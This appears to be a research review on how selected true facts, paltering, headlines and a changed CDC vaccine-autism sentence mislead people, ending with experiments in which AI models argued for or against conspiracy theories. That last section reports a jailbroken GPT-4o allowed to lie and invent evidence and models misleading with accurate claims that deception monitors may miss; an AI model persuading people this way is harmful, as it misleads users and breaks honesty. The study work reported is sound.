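The comparison in the second study has a weakness because the researchers reused the control group from the first study, which had answered up to eleven days earlier. People were therefore not randomly assigned to read true headlines or to be controls. The analysis corrects for participants' earlier attitudes to the vaccines, but it can't correct for everything else that may have differed between the two samples.

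How much do these null results rule out? The first study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size f = 0.1, and the second an 80% chance. Here f is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers within a group. If one group of three differs from the other two by a distance d, the standard deviation of the three averages is 0.47 × d. In the first study, answers within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so

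0.47 × d ÷ 2.2 = 0.1, which gives d ≈ 0.47 points.

That is about 8% of the length of the 1-to-7 scale. The debunked Facebook posts lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points, which would be only 0.09 points on this scale. With about 420 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups would detect a drop that small less than one time in ten. Correcting for earlier attitudes would raise that to only about one time in six.

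The null results are therefore good evidence that a single headline doesn't have a large effect on intentions. They don't contradict the Facebook experiments, and they can't show whether true and false headlines differ in their effects, because both effects could be real but too small to detect.

de Saint Laurent and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis with "strong evidence" for no effect in the first study. Such an analysis compares the hypothesis of no effect with a hypothesis about how large an effect would be. If that second hypothesis gives much of its weight to large effects, data that fit a tiny effect will count in favor of none.

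*The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* (Kuru, Stecula and colleagues, 2021) used whole news clips, which are longer than headlines, and still found no effect of a frightening true story. In early 2019, during a measles outbreak, the researchers showed each of 2,345 Americans one of six videos edited from television news. In one, a mother regretted vaccinating her son against measles, mumps and rubella because of the side effects he had suffered. Kuru and colleagues place such stories in "a gray zone between accurate and misleading information". The side effects may be real, but viewers may overestimate how common or serious they are.

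The mother's story, shown alone, did not change views or intentions compared with a video about aspirin. A clip of the immunologist Anthony Fauci explaining the vaccine's safety and effectiveness did lower perceived risk, so participants' opinions were not completely fixed, and the experiment could detect at least one clip's effect.

### The CDC's new sentence about autism

An experiment on a CDC web page, published in *Science* in April 2026, found that wording about vaccines affected both beliefs and intentions. The page used to say there was no link between vaccines and autism. Since November 19, 2025, it has described "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a causal role for infant vaccines.

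In a study of more than 2,900 American adults, European researchers showed some participants one of the two versions, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026). Those who read the new version thought side effects were more likely, were less certain that vaccines were safe, and were less inclined to get vaccinated than those who read the old one. The difference did not depend on participants' politics.

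The Viennese life-science network LISAvienna reports that a third group read neither version. The researchers needed this group to tell whether the new wording raised doubts or the old wording calmed them, and they concluded that both happened. The new text also reduced trust in the CDC, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

This experiment tested true-but-misleading content only if the new wording is accurate, which is disputed. The best argument that it is accurate is that a study can show an effect is smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. In this strict sense, studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism, but they also have not ruled it out for any other exposure, such as eating carrots.

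Scientists who object to the page think it is wrong as well as misleading. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the new language contradicts decades of research and that groups including the Coalition of Autism Scientists and the Autism Science Foundation protested. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* called the change anti-science.

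Their case is strongest against the words "not an evidence-based claim". A claim is evidence-based if good evidence supports it, and by that ordinary standard "vaccines do not cause autism" qualifies. If a claim also had to exclude every remote possibility, no statement that a medicine is free of some side effect would be evidence-based. Researchers also commonly say they have "ruled out" an effect when they have excluded any effect large enough to matter, and in that sense the CDC's sentence is false.

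The text in the experiment went further, in a sentence quoted by CIDRAP: "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities." This claim is about what officials did, so the limits of statistics can't make it true. It is false if officials examined the studies and found them weak.

Readers of the new version therefore saw a sentence that is true on a strict reading, along with others that many scientists consider false. The experiment shows that the whole text changed beliefs, but not how much the strictly true sentence contributed. To measure that, researchers would need another group that read only the statement that studies have not ruled out a link.

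That sentence could mislead by itself. In MedShadow's opinion piece *The CDC’s New Autism Language Isn’t Caution, It’s Confusion*, a psychiatrist who works with autistic young people writes that to anxious parents it sounds like "Maybe vaccines really do cause autism, and no one told us." Replacing "there is no link" with a statement that officials ignored the evidence for one is not a subtle change, although the University of Copenhagen (2026), which had researchers on the team, presents the study as evidence that "even subtle changes in language" matter.

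### Why the results differ

Allen and colleagues compared true and false articles that language models had written for the experiment in much the same form. Fay and colleagues let people and models write their own messages, so part of truth's advantage may have come from truthful writers having more to say or finding it easier to say well. The Facebook headlines were natural content and were not matched. Matched articles remove many of these differences, so they are better for measuring what falsity adds, though natural content better represents what people actually see.

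The experiments also measured different things. Allen and colleagues asked about feelings and opinions, while de Saint Laurent and colleagues asked whether people intended to get vaccinated. Someone who needs the vaccine to travel may worry more about blood clots after reading a headline and still intend to get vaccinated. In de Saint Laurent and colleagues' third study, people's ratings of a false headline's accuracy had practically no correlation with their intention to get vaccinated (−0.02). In the persuasion game, people evaluated messages, but a reader can find a message persuasive without changing her mind.

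But the choice of outcome can't explain everything, because the mother's story in Kuru and colleagues' experiment didn't change even perceived risk. Length can't explain it either, since that story was a news clip and the CDC's text was a few sentences. What people already know probably matters as much as the choice of outcome. In a simple model, a person's opinion is the average of the ratings supported by each story she has seen. Suppose she rates a policy at 80 out of 100 and then reads a story that supports a rating of 20. Her rating falls to 68 if it was based on four earlier stories, but only to 79.4 if it was based on 99.

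By June 2021, unvaccinated adults had seen far more than 99 stories about COVID-19 vaccines, while few Americans had read as much about a particular decision on interest rates. But unlike people, the model treats all stories alike. People may give a CDC statement more weight than one mother's experience, which would help explain why the CDC's wording had an effect and her story did not.

| Experiment | Design | Comparison | Result |
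|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | AI-written news articles, positive or negative | Selected facts, exaggerations and fabrications | Lies had a large effect on feelings and opinions, but no larger than selected facts |
| Fay and colleagues | Four experiments, 4,607 participants | Messages written to be true and messages written to be false | True messages were more persuasive |
| Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, second experiment | 200 videos, 193 viewers | Real news and invented news | Viewers believed 56% of true and 52% of false videos; speakers expected 67% and 51% |
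| de Saint Laurent and colleagues, first two studies | One vaccine headline among three, 1,863 participants in the pooled analysis | True, false and neutral headlines | No significant effect on vaccination intentions |
| Kuru and colleagues | Television news clips, 2,345 participants | A mother's story of side effects and a video about aspirin | No effect of the story when shown alone |
| CDC wording, reported by Nautilus | Online survey, more than 2,900 participants | New statement, old statement and neither | The new statement raised perceived risk and lowered vaccination intentions |

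## Why do selected facts mislead readers who could allow for the selection?

In Allen and colleagues' experiment, selected facts changed opinions as much as fabrications did. This is surprising in one respect, because a reader can allow for selection without checking any facts, simply by considering who chose the evidence and giving it less weight. A short calculation shows how much less weight she should give it.

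### Three readers of the same three studies

A treatment either works or doesn't, and at the start the odds are even. Each study of it comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.4 if it doesn't. A sender who has seen ten studies shows a reader three positive ones. Because the starting odds are even, Bayes' rule gives

belief that it works = P(what she saw, if it works) ÷ [P(what she saw, if it works) + P(what she saw, if it doesn't)].

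One reader takes the three studies as a random sample of the ten. Three positives out of three have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 if the treatment works and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it doesn't, so her belief is

0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.064) = 84%.

Another reader knows that the sender shows three positive studies whenever he has at least three. All she learns is that he had at least three. The probability that he had none, one or two is

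0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸ = 0.0016 if the treatment works, and

0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ = 0.1673 if it doesn't.

The 10 and the 45 count the ways to pick which one or two of the ten studies are positive. Subtracting from 1 gives the probability of at least three, and her belief is

0.9984 ÷ (0.9984 + 0.8327) = 55%.

A third reader assumes that the other seven studies were negative. Exactly three positives out of ten have a probability of 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ = 0.0090 if the treatment works and 120 × 0.4³ × 0.6⁷ = 0.2150 if it doesn't. Her belief is

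0.0090 ÷ (0.0090 + 0.2150) = 4%.

All three saw the same accurate evidence. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how it reached them, and nothing in the three studies can settle which assumption is right. Each positive study multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, and each negative one by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so it is easy to work out what someone who saw all ten studies should believe:

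| Positive studies out of ten | Belief justified by all ten |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 7 | 86% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The sender could have any of these records and still show the same three studies. The trusting reader's 84% is about right if seven of the ten studies were positive, and far too high if only three or four were. If the sender had a hundred studies to choose from, he would almost certainly find three positive ones whether or not the treatment worked, so a reader who knew this should stay at 50%.

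### How a skeptical reader could force disclosure

In some situations, a reader is right to assume that any study she isn't shown was not positive. Suppose the sender wants people to believe in the treatment, can show as many of his ten studies as he likes, and can't forge a result. Readers know all this. If all ten studies are positive, he will show all ten, since nobody with a worse record can match that. If nine are positive, he will show nine, because readers who see eight will conclude that he had only eight. The same reasoning applies to every lower number. A sender who shows three positive studies must have had exactly three, so hiding the other seven gains him nothing, and the reader's belief in the treatment should be 4%.

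Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. If unraveling happened everywhere, selective evidence would mislead nobody, and no law would have to make sellers reveal what they know.

It depends on strong assumptions. Readers must be able to verify the evidence and know which conclusion the sender favors. The sender must also be able to disclose all the evidence freely. If an article has room for only three studies, a sender with ten positive studies looks the same as one with three, and readers are back at 55%.

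Readers must also know what evidence the sender has. *Who Should Know What and Why?* (Ndiaye, 2026) cites a 1985 result by Ronald Dye that unraveling can fail if the sender may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there is just one study of the treatment, and readers think there is a 50% chance that the sender has seen it. He shows a positive result and keeps quiet about a negative one. A negative result has probability 0.3 if the treatment works and 0.6 if it doesn't, so readers encounter silence with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it works and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if it doesn't. Silence therefore lowers their belief that the treatment works from 50% to 45%, while the negative result would have lowered it to 33%. A sender who has the negative result is better off keeping quiet, because readers can't tell him apart from a sender who hasn't seen the study.

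When readers are even slightly unsure why evidence is missing, a source can withhold some of it without readers assuming the worst. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) shows this in a model with a tiny chance that evidence never reaches the public, as when a website goes down.

Ndiaye argues that on social media and in the news, readers usually don't know that anyone had a choice about what to show them, so they can't infer anything from what is missing. To reproduce this in an experiment, he gave 1,200 American adults the verified answers to four questions about immigration statistics and let them decide which answers to pass on to people who had gotten the questions wrong or didn't know. Two of the answers supported the sender's position on immigration and two undermined it. The recipients never learned that someone had chosen which answers to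 send them.

Senders passed on more than 80% of the facts that went against their politics, but they passed on facts that supported their politics about 8 percentage points more often. The gap roughly doubled when recipients were going to divide a donation between a group that favors immigration and one that opposes it, mostly because senders withheld more of the unwelcome facts. Most facts still got through, so recipients who took what they received at face value would usually not have gone far wrong, which may be one reason people tend to trust the evidence they are given.

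### Readers who know that evidence is missing

Unraveling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game where senders had private information and receivers had to act on what the senders told them. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders withheld.

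People might do better if someone told them outright that they were getting only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a store manager had him handcuffed for trespassing. Some students read the background to a case and the arguments for one side. Others read both sides and voted for the plaintiff or the defendant. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff.

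To make the task as easy as they could, the psychologists repeatedly reminded the one-sided readers that the voters had seen both sides. They also limited the arguments to facts in the background, so a student who read only Thornton's arguments could have worked out the drugstore's arguments.

Students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff. Those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. The one-sided readers were also more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who read both sides. They should have been less sure, because they had to guess at the missing arguments as well as the votes. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those of students who read only the plaintiff's side were clearly worse. Brenner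 and colleagues argue that confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together, and that one side's story usually fits together better than two conflicting ones.

The gap was larger when the students watched actors argue two of the cases on video for nearly four minutes a side. Students who heard only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.6 votes, and those who heard only the defendant's predicted 7.7.

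In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the 149 participants, before they made their prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Without this question, the predictions of students who read the plaintiff's arguments and students who read the defendant's differed by an average of 7.1 votes out of 20. In one case, the two groups predicted 15.7 and 5.9 votes. With the question, the average gap was 2.7. The students who were asked rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Students could therefore judge the other side fairly, but they made little use of that judgment unless someone asked for it.

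With legal arguments, it can be unclear how much a reader should correct for the selection. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used a task with an exact answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants in Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

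In one task the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who guessed "above" saw the first four. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, where the average is 70, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110.

The four visible numbers average 130. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their estimates averaged 109.8. Participants who had to remember the hidden numbers averaged 119.4, almost halfway from the control group's average to the 130 they would have reached by ignoring the hidden numbers.

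Enke measures this with a neglect parameter, χ:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers.

In this task χ is (119.4 − 110) ÷ (130 − 110) = 0.47. Over all eight tasks, χ was 0.4 to 0.6 higher for the 74 participants with selected numbers than for the 38 in the control group. Across this group and two similar ones, about half of the participants followed a consistent rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers, so the average doesn't show that most people corrected halfway. In the treatment example, such a population would have some readers at 84% and others at 55%, with few in between.

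Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers don't come to mind, especially when people are busy with the visible ones. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the neglect. When Enke asked, almost 80% of participants knew the average of the numbers above 100 and of those below it. In another version, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no selection to correct for and participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged only the visible numbers. Neglect also increased when the visible numbers were harder to add up, though correcting for the hidden ones was no harder.

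A one-line hint to also pay attention to the numbers not shown lowered the average χ from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Telling participants the true answer after each round did not help, although Jin and colleagues' results suggest that repeated feedback makes receivers more skeptical. The difference may be that feedback in Enke's task doesn't clearly reveal a mistake. Even an estimate that correctly allows for the selection usually misses the true average, because the hidden numbers are rarely exactly 70, so participants can attribute a miss to bad luck.

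People also neglect selection when they learn from other people's results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (*Everyday Econometricians*, 2024) found strong evidence of this in an investment game, and the problem was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This fits the idea that skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the results others see are better than a typical project's.

### What an omission implies

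Some readers think about what a speaker left out and draw the wrong conclusion. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, which means telling them what is true and relevant and giving as much information as they need. They use this assumption to work out more than the speaker said, and Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. If a speaker mentions three studies that found a treatment effective but omits seven that didn't, a listener will conclude that there were no such studies, because she assumes a cooperative speaker would have mentioned them.

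This is the reverse of the skeptic's inference in the disclosure theory, where readers take silence as bad news. In Grice's best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job in a letter that says only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because the professor must know how good he is and would have praised him if he could. Readers can switch between the two inferences, depending on what they think the writer knows and wants.

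Implicature can also push a reader's belief further than neglect does. A reader who forgets the other studies reaches a belief of 84%. If she knows there were ten studies and takes the speaker's silence to mean that none disagreed, the odds become 1.75¹⁰, or about 269 to 1, a belief of 99.6%.

Rogers and colleagues argue that paltering works because it exploits such conversational norms, and they tested it in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of land that was worth much more to a buyer who planned to develop it commercially. The researchers' assistants played the buyers, all of whom had commercial plans. When the owner asked about those plans, the buyer admitted them, falsely claimed he would build homes, or paltered with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

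| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price owners would accept | Buyer's honesty (1–7), once owners knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The palter misled nearly as many owners as the lie did. The owners had asked a direct question, knew that the buyer wanted a low price and got an answer about something else. A skeptical owner would have reasoned that a buyer who planned to build homes would have said so. Few seem to have done this, and before learning the truth, owners trusted paltering buyers as much as honest ones.

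After learning the truth, the owners rated palterers and liars as similarly dishonest. The small difference was not statistically significant, though with about 27 owners per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In an online version with 155 participants, people also rated the palter about as unethical as the lie.

People judge themselves more kindly when they palter, or mislead with true statements, than when they lie. In a survey of 184 executives, 32% said they were being honest when they paltered in negotiations, compared with 5% when they lied outright. Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper that reports the survey, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that this survey was the only part of the paper for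 which she was involved in collecting data, and the fourth doesn't know.

Other experiments in the paper support the same conclusion. In one, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some could either tell the truth or lie, and others could either tell the truth or palter about how smoothly the car drove. The palter was less likely to sell the car than the lie was, but 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. In two further experiments, people who paltered rated their behavior as more moral than their targets rated it. A palterer can say in his defense that his words were true, but his target cares about what they led her to believe. People also judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. Grice's account helps explain this, because someone who asks a question has told the speaker exactly what is relevant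 to her.

A headline can mislead in a similar way even when its article leaves nothing out. Readers expect the headline to give the main point, so a headline about a minor detail implies that the detail is the main point. Ecker and colleagues gave 51 students invented articles in which a rate, such as the burglary rate, had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half of the students saw a headline that matched the main trend, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the others saw one like "Number of Burglaries Going Up". According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, students who saw the misleading headlines later scored 46% on a quiz about the articles, compared with 58% for the others.

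The size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few students, but missing facts can't explain a headline's influence on people who have read the whole article. Ecker and colleagues suggest that the headline steers readers towards one interpretation, and they then struggle to update their memory when the article contradicts it. Headlines on opinion pieces had no effect on memory. According to Pacific Standard, news readers may not be watching for a mismatch between headline and article, and perhaps they are more on guard when they know that the writer has a view.

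### When would a warning help?

If people are misled because the missing evidence doesn't come to mind, then a reminder should help, even one that contains no new evidence. Enke's hint and Brenner and colleagues' question were both reminders of this kind, and each removed a large part of the error.

If implicature explains the effect, a different kind of warning should help. Reminding a reader that something may be missing helps little if she has already concluded that the speaker had nothing to add. She needs a reason to stop assuming that he is cooperating, such as learning that he earns a commission. But the landowners already knew that the buyer's interests conflicted with theirs, and the palter still misled most of them. Readers may need to be told that the speaker is choosing his words to mislead, and few people are in a position to know that.

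Readers can't learn from a warning what the missing evidence contains. In the treatment example, a warning can justify moving from 84% to 55% at most. If the other seven studies were negative, someone who saw all ten should be at 4%. Showing only three therefore misleads a reader who ignores the selection by 80 points, and one who allows for it perfectly by 51 points. Only the seven missing studies can close the remaining gap. A reader who overreacts to the warning and assumes the missing studies were negative will be just as wrong if most of them were positive.

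Ecker and colleagues' account suggests that supplying the missing evidence late may not be enough to correct a reader's first impression. Their students had the full trend in front of them but remembered less of it when the headline had implied the opposite. If first impressions are hard to update, contrary evidence should work better before or beside the misleading claim than several paragraphs after it.

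Warnings were also unusually likely to work in the experiments with reminders, because participants could reconstruct what was missing. Enke's hidden numbers averaged 70 or 130 under a rule everybody knew, and participants could infer the drugstore's arguments from the background to the case. Someone who saw the headline about the doctor in Miami could remind herself that it left something out, but couldn't work out from it how many people had taken the vaccine without harm.

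## Can an AI mislead people with mostly accurate claims?

An AI model in a conversation can pick facts to suit one person's doubts and answer her objections, so it might persuade people more with selective evidence than a headline, which is the same for every reader. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. When the model argued for the theory, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.8 points.

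### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI classifier sent back anyone who sounded convinced either way. A model condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Common subjects included the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, election fraud and the origin of COVID-19. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that would argue either for or against the theory. Participants could send the model up to ten messages, and then they rated the statement again.

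This experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so belief shift is measured from each person's earlier answer. This is less of a problem than in many experiments. In *Just the Facts*, people who started at about 80 and talked to an AI about unrelated subjects fell by only 1.4 points. People who start near the middle of the scale also have about as much room to drift up as down, and drift can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved in opposite directions.

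The first experiment used a "jailbroken" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second experiment gave the same instructions to the ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. Belief rose 11.9 points in the second experiment, and later results imply a rise of roughly 14 points in the first. OpenAI's safety training did not stop GPT-4o from arguing for a conspiracy theory on request.

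The fourth experiment tested four of the most capable models of their time, again with permission to lie. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a theory, so a developer can evidently train a model to refuse, though this protects only the people who talk to that model.

Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one. Participants also wrote a mock social media post. Conversations against a theory greatly improved these posts, while conversations in favor of one had little effect on them. Some people who had become more inclined to believe a theory were apparently not ready to promote it, which would limit the total effect because they wouldn't spread the belief to others.

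In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more collaborative, with stronger arguments and more information that was new to them. They didn't see it as more biased, and their trust in AI rose more. Novelty may explain part of this, since someone who is unsure about the September 11 attacks has probably heard the official account many times. The result is a problem for developers who train models on people's ratings, because that training could reward models for arguing for such theories.

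### When the model had to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", even if the theory it was promoting was untrue. To check whether it did, they had one AI model extract the factual claims from each conversation and another look up each claim online and score it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).

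| Experiment | Model and instructions | Average accuracy, arguing against | Average accuracy, arguing for | Rise in belief, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Jailbroken GPT-4o, allowed to lie | 79 | 70 | about 14 points (implied) |
| Second | Ordinary GPT-4o, allowed to lie | 89 | 77 | 11.9 points |
| Third | Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 91 | 90 | 4.8 points |

Most of the models' claims supporting the theories were accurate, even when the models were free to lie. Only 19.7% of the jailbroken model's claims supporting a theory scored below 40 for accuracy. Instructing the model to be accurate raised the average score from 77 to 90 without retraining, so it could have avoided many of its earlier falsehoods.

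The instruction also cut the rise in belief by more than half, partly because the model argued for fewer theories. In about 15% of the conversations, its first reply made no real attempt to persuade. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often opened by advocating the theory, then presented accurate information and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations, compared with 11.2 points when the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory from the start.

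The other part is that the model's arguments were weaker when it did try. The average rise in those conversations follows from the numbers above:

0.854 × rise when it tried − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8, so the rise when it tried was about 8.1 points.

The instruction removed 7.1 points (11.9 − 4.8). About 4 of these came from weaker arguments (11.9 − 8.1), and about 3 from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory (8.1 − 4.8).

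A separate analysis agrees with this. Among theories the model was willing to promote, its arguments in favor moved belief 3.2 points less than its arguments against, or about 8 points compared with 11.2. The researchers describe the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller than in the second experiment, but 8 is 67% of that experiment's 11.9 points, so the effect was probably 67% as large, not 67% smaller. Reading their comparison with the jailbroken model the same way gives the figure of roughly 14 points for the first experiment.

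The split between the two causes is approximate. The model probably gave up most often on theories with the least evidence, so the remaining conversations were about theories that are easier to defend with facts. If so, comparing arguments for the same theories would show that accuracy weakened them by more than the estimated 4 points. Participants were also not randomly assigned between the second and third experiments. Arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both groups, though, which suggests that the groups were about equally easy to persuade.

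The researchers also told the model to aim for logical accuracy as well as persuasion. A model told to do this may hedge more or claim less than the evidence allows, which could make it less persuasive. The 4-point drop therefore reflects the effect of the whole instruction, and the absence of lies may explain only part of it.

### True claims and a false conclusion

In the third experiment, 5.9% of the model's claims were still false, so the experiment did not test the effect of true statements alone. At that rate, a conversation with 20 claims would contain about one false claim, which can be enough to persuade someone. For example, a person might dismiss 19 suggestive facts about the September 11 attacks but believe a conspiracy theory because the twentieth claim is an invented confession.

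To check whether the model's persuasiveness depended on false claims, the researchers looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment. Belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. If the false claims had been responsible, these conversations should have had much less effect than the others. In the third experiment, they raised belief about as much as the average conversation in which the model tried to persuade.

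But accuracy varied with the subject and was not randomly assigned. A model can be both accurate and persuasive when there is a lot of real evidence for a theory, but it cannot be both when there is none. Some of the increases in belief may also not be errors. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so a person who takes a laboratory leak more seriously after hearing accurate evidence for it may be better informed.

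The researchers distinguish between the truth of each claim and the truth of the conclusion. A fact-check scores claims one at a time, but the participant forms a belief about the theory. For example, a model arguing that NASA faked the moon landings could point out that the flag in the photographs stands out from its pole and that the moon has no air to blow it. Both claims are true, but the argument leaves out the horizontal rod along the flag's top edge. In *Just the Facts*, an AI arguing against conspiracy theories supplied that missing fact.

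This is paltering, the tactic that misled most of the landowners in Rogers and colleagues' negotiation. The researchers expect paltering to be hard to catch, because fact-checkers have no false claim to flag and automated systems that monitor AI for deception may have the same trouble.

People who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and had to answer questions to show they understood this. A second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation, explained what was wrong with the false claims. After this correction, participants typically believed the theory less than they had before the experiment.

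Belief also fell considerably after the correction in the third experiment, where the second AI had few false claims to correct. The notice may have caused much of that drop, or the second AI may have supplied facts that the first had left out. The conditions were unusually favorable for correction. It came within minutes, participants knew that the first AI was unreliable, and the second AI had a full record of what the first had said. Someone who hears a misleading argument from a chatbot at home would usually have none of these advantages.

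### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

Lying seems to have made GPT-4o more persuasive about conspiracy theories. It may help less in ordinary politics, where both sides have many true facts to cite. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

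The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Models told to present plenty of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

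Models that made more claims got a larger share of them wrong. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of accurate claims still roughly doubled.

The same pattern appears in the conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions:

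| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims (calculated) | about 5 | about 16 |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | about 1 | about 7 |

We can't tell from these numbers whether the additional false claims persuaded anyone. They may have been a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the usual instruction to present facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the reported p-value, the experiment rules out a gain from fabrication of more than about 0.3 points.

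This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. With ten claims per conversation, that is one more false claim in every four conversations. The experiment can't rule out that this small increase produced an average gain of 0.3 points. That would be more than a point per false claim, several times the 0.3 points associated with an additional claim of any kind.

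A second analysis used all the conditions in the three experiments, which differed much more in accuracy. In simplified form, it was

average change in opinion = a + b × inaccurate claims + c × all claims + error.

Because the equation already includes the total number of claims, b shows whether a condition was more persuasive when more of its claims were false. b was not significantly above zero in any of the experiments. The conditions also differed in model and instructions, so the analysis isolates the effect of falsity less cleanly than an experiment that swaps true claims for false ones. But the result agrees with the one for Allen and colleagues' news articles, in which fabrications moved readers no more than selected facts did.

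These experiments concerned political opinions, so they show that the models persuaded people but not that the models misled anyone. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

### Taking away the facts

*Just the Facts* tested whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on facts by removing elements of the conversation one at a time. Participants already believed a conspiracy theory, and the AI argued against it in every version. In the standard version, GPT-4 answered each person's reasons with evidence, and belief fell by 10.9 points.

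In one variation, the researchers prompted the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. It still said the theory was false, but otherwise used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and in 91% of first messages it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events. The model made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

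None of the other changes clearly weakened the effect:

| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None (standard version) | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants are told that it is a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
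| The AI uses no facts | 3.8 points |

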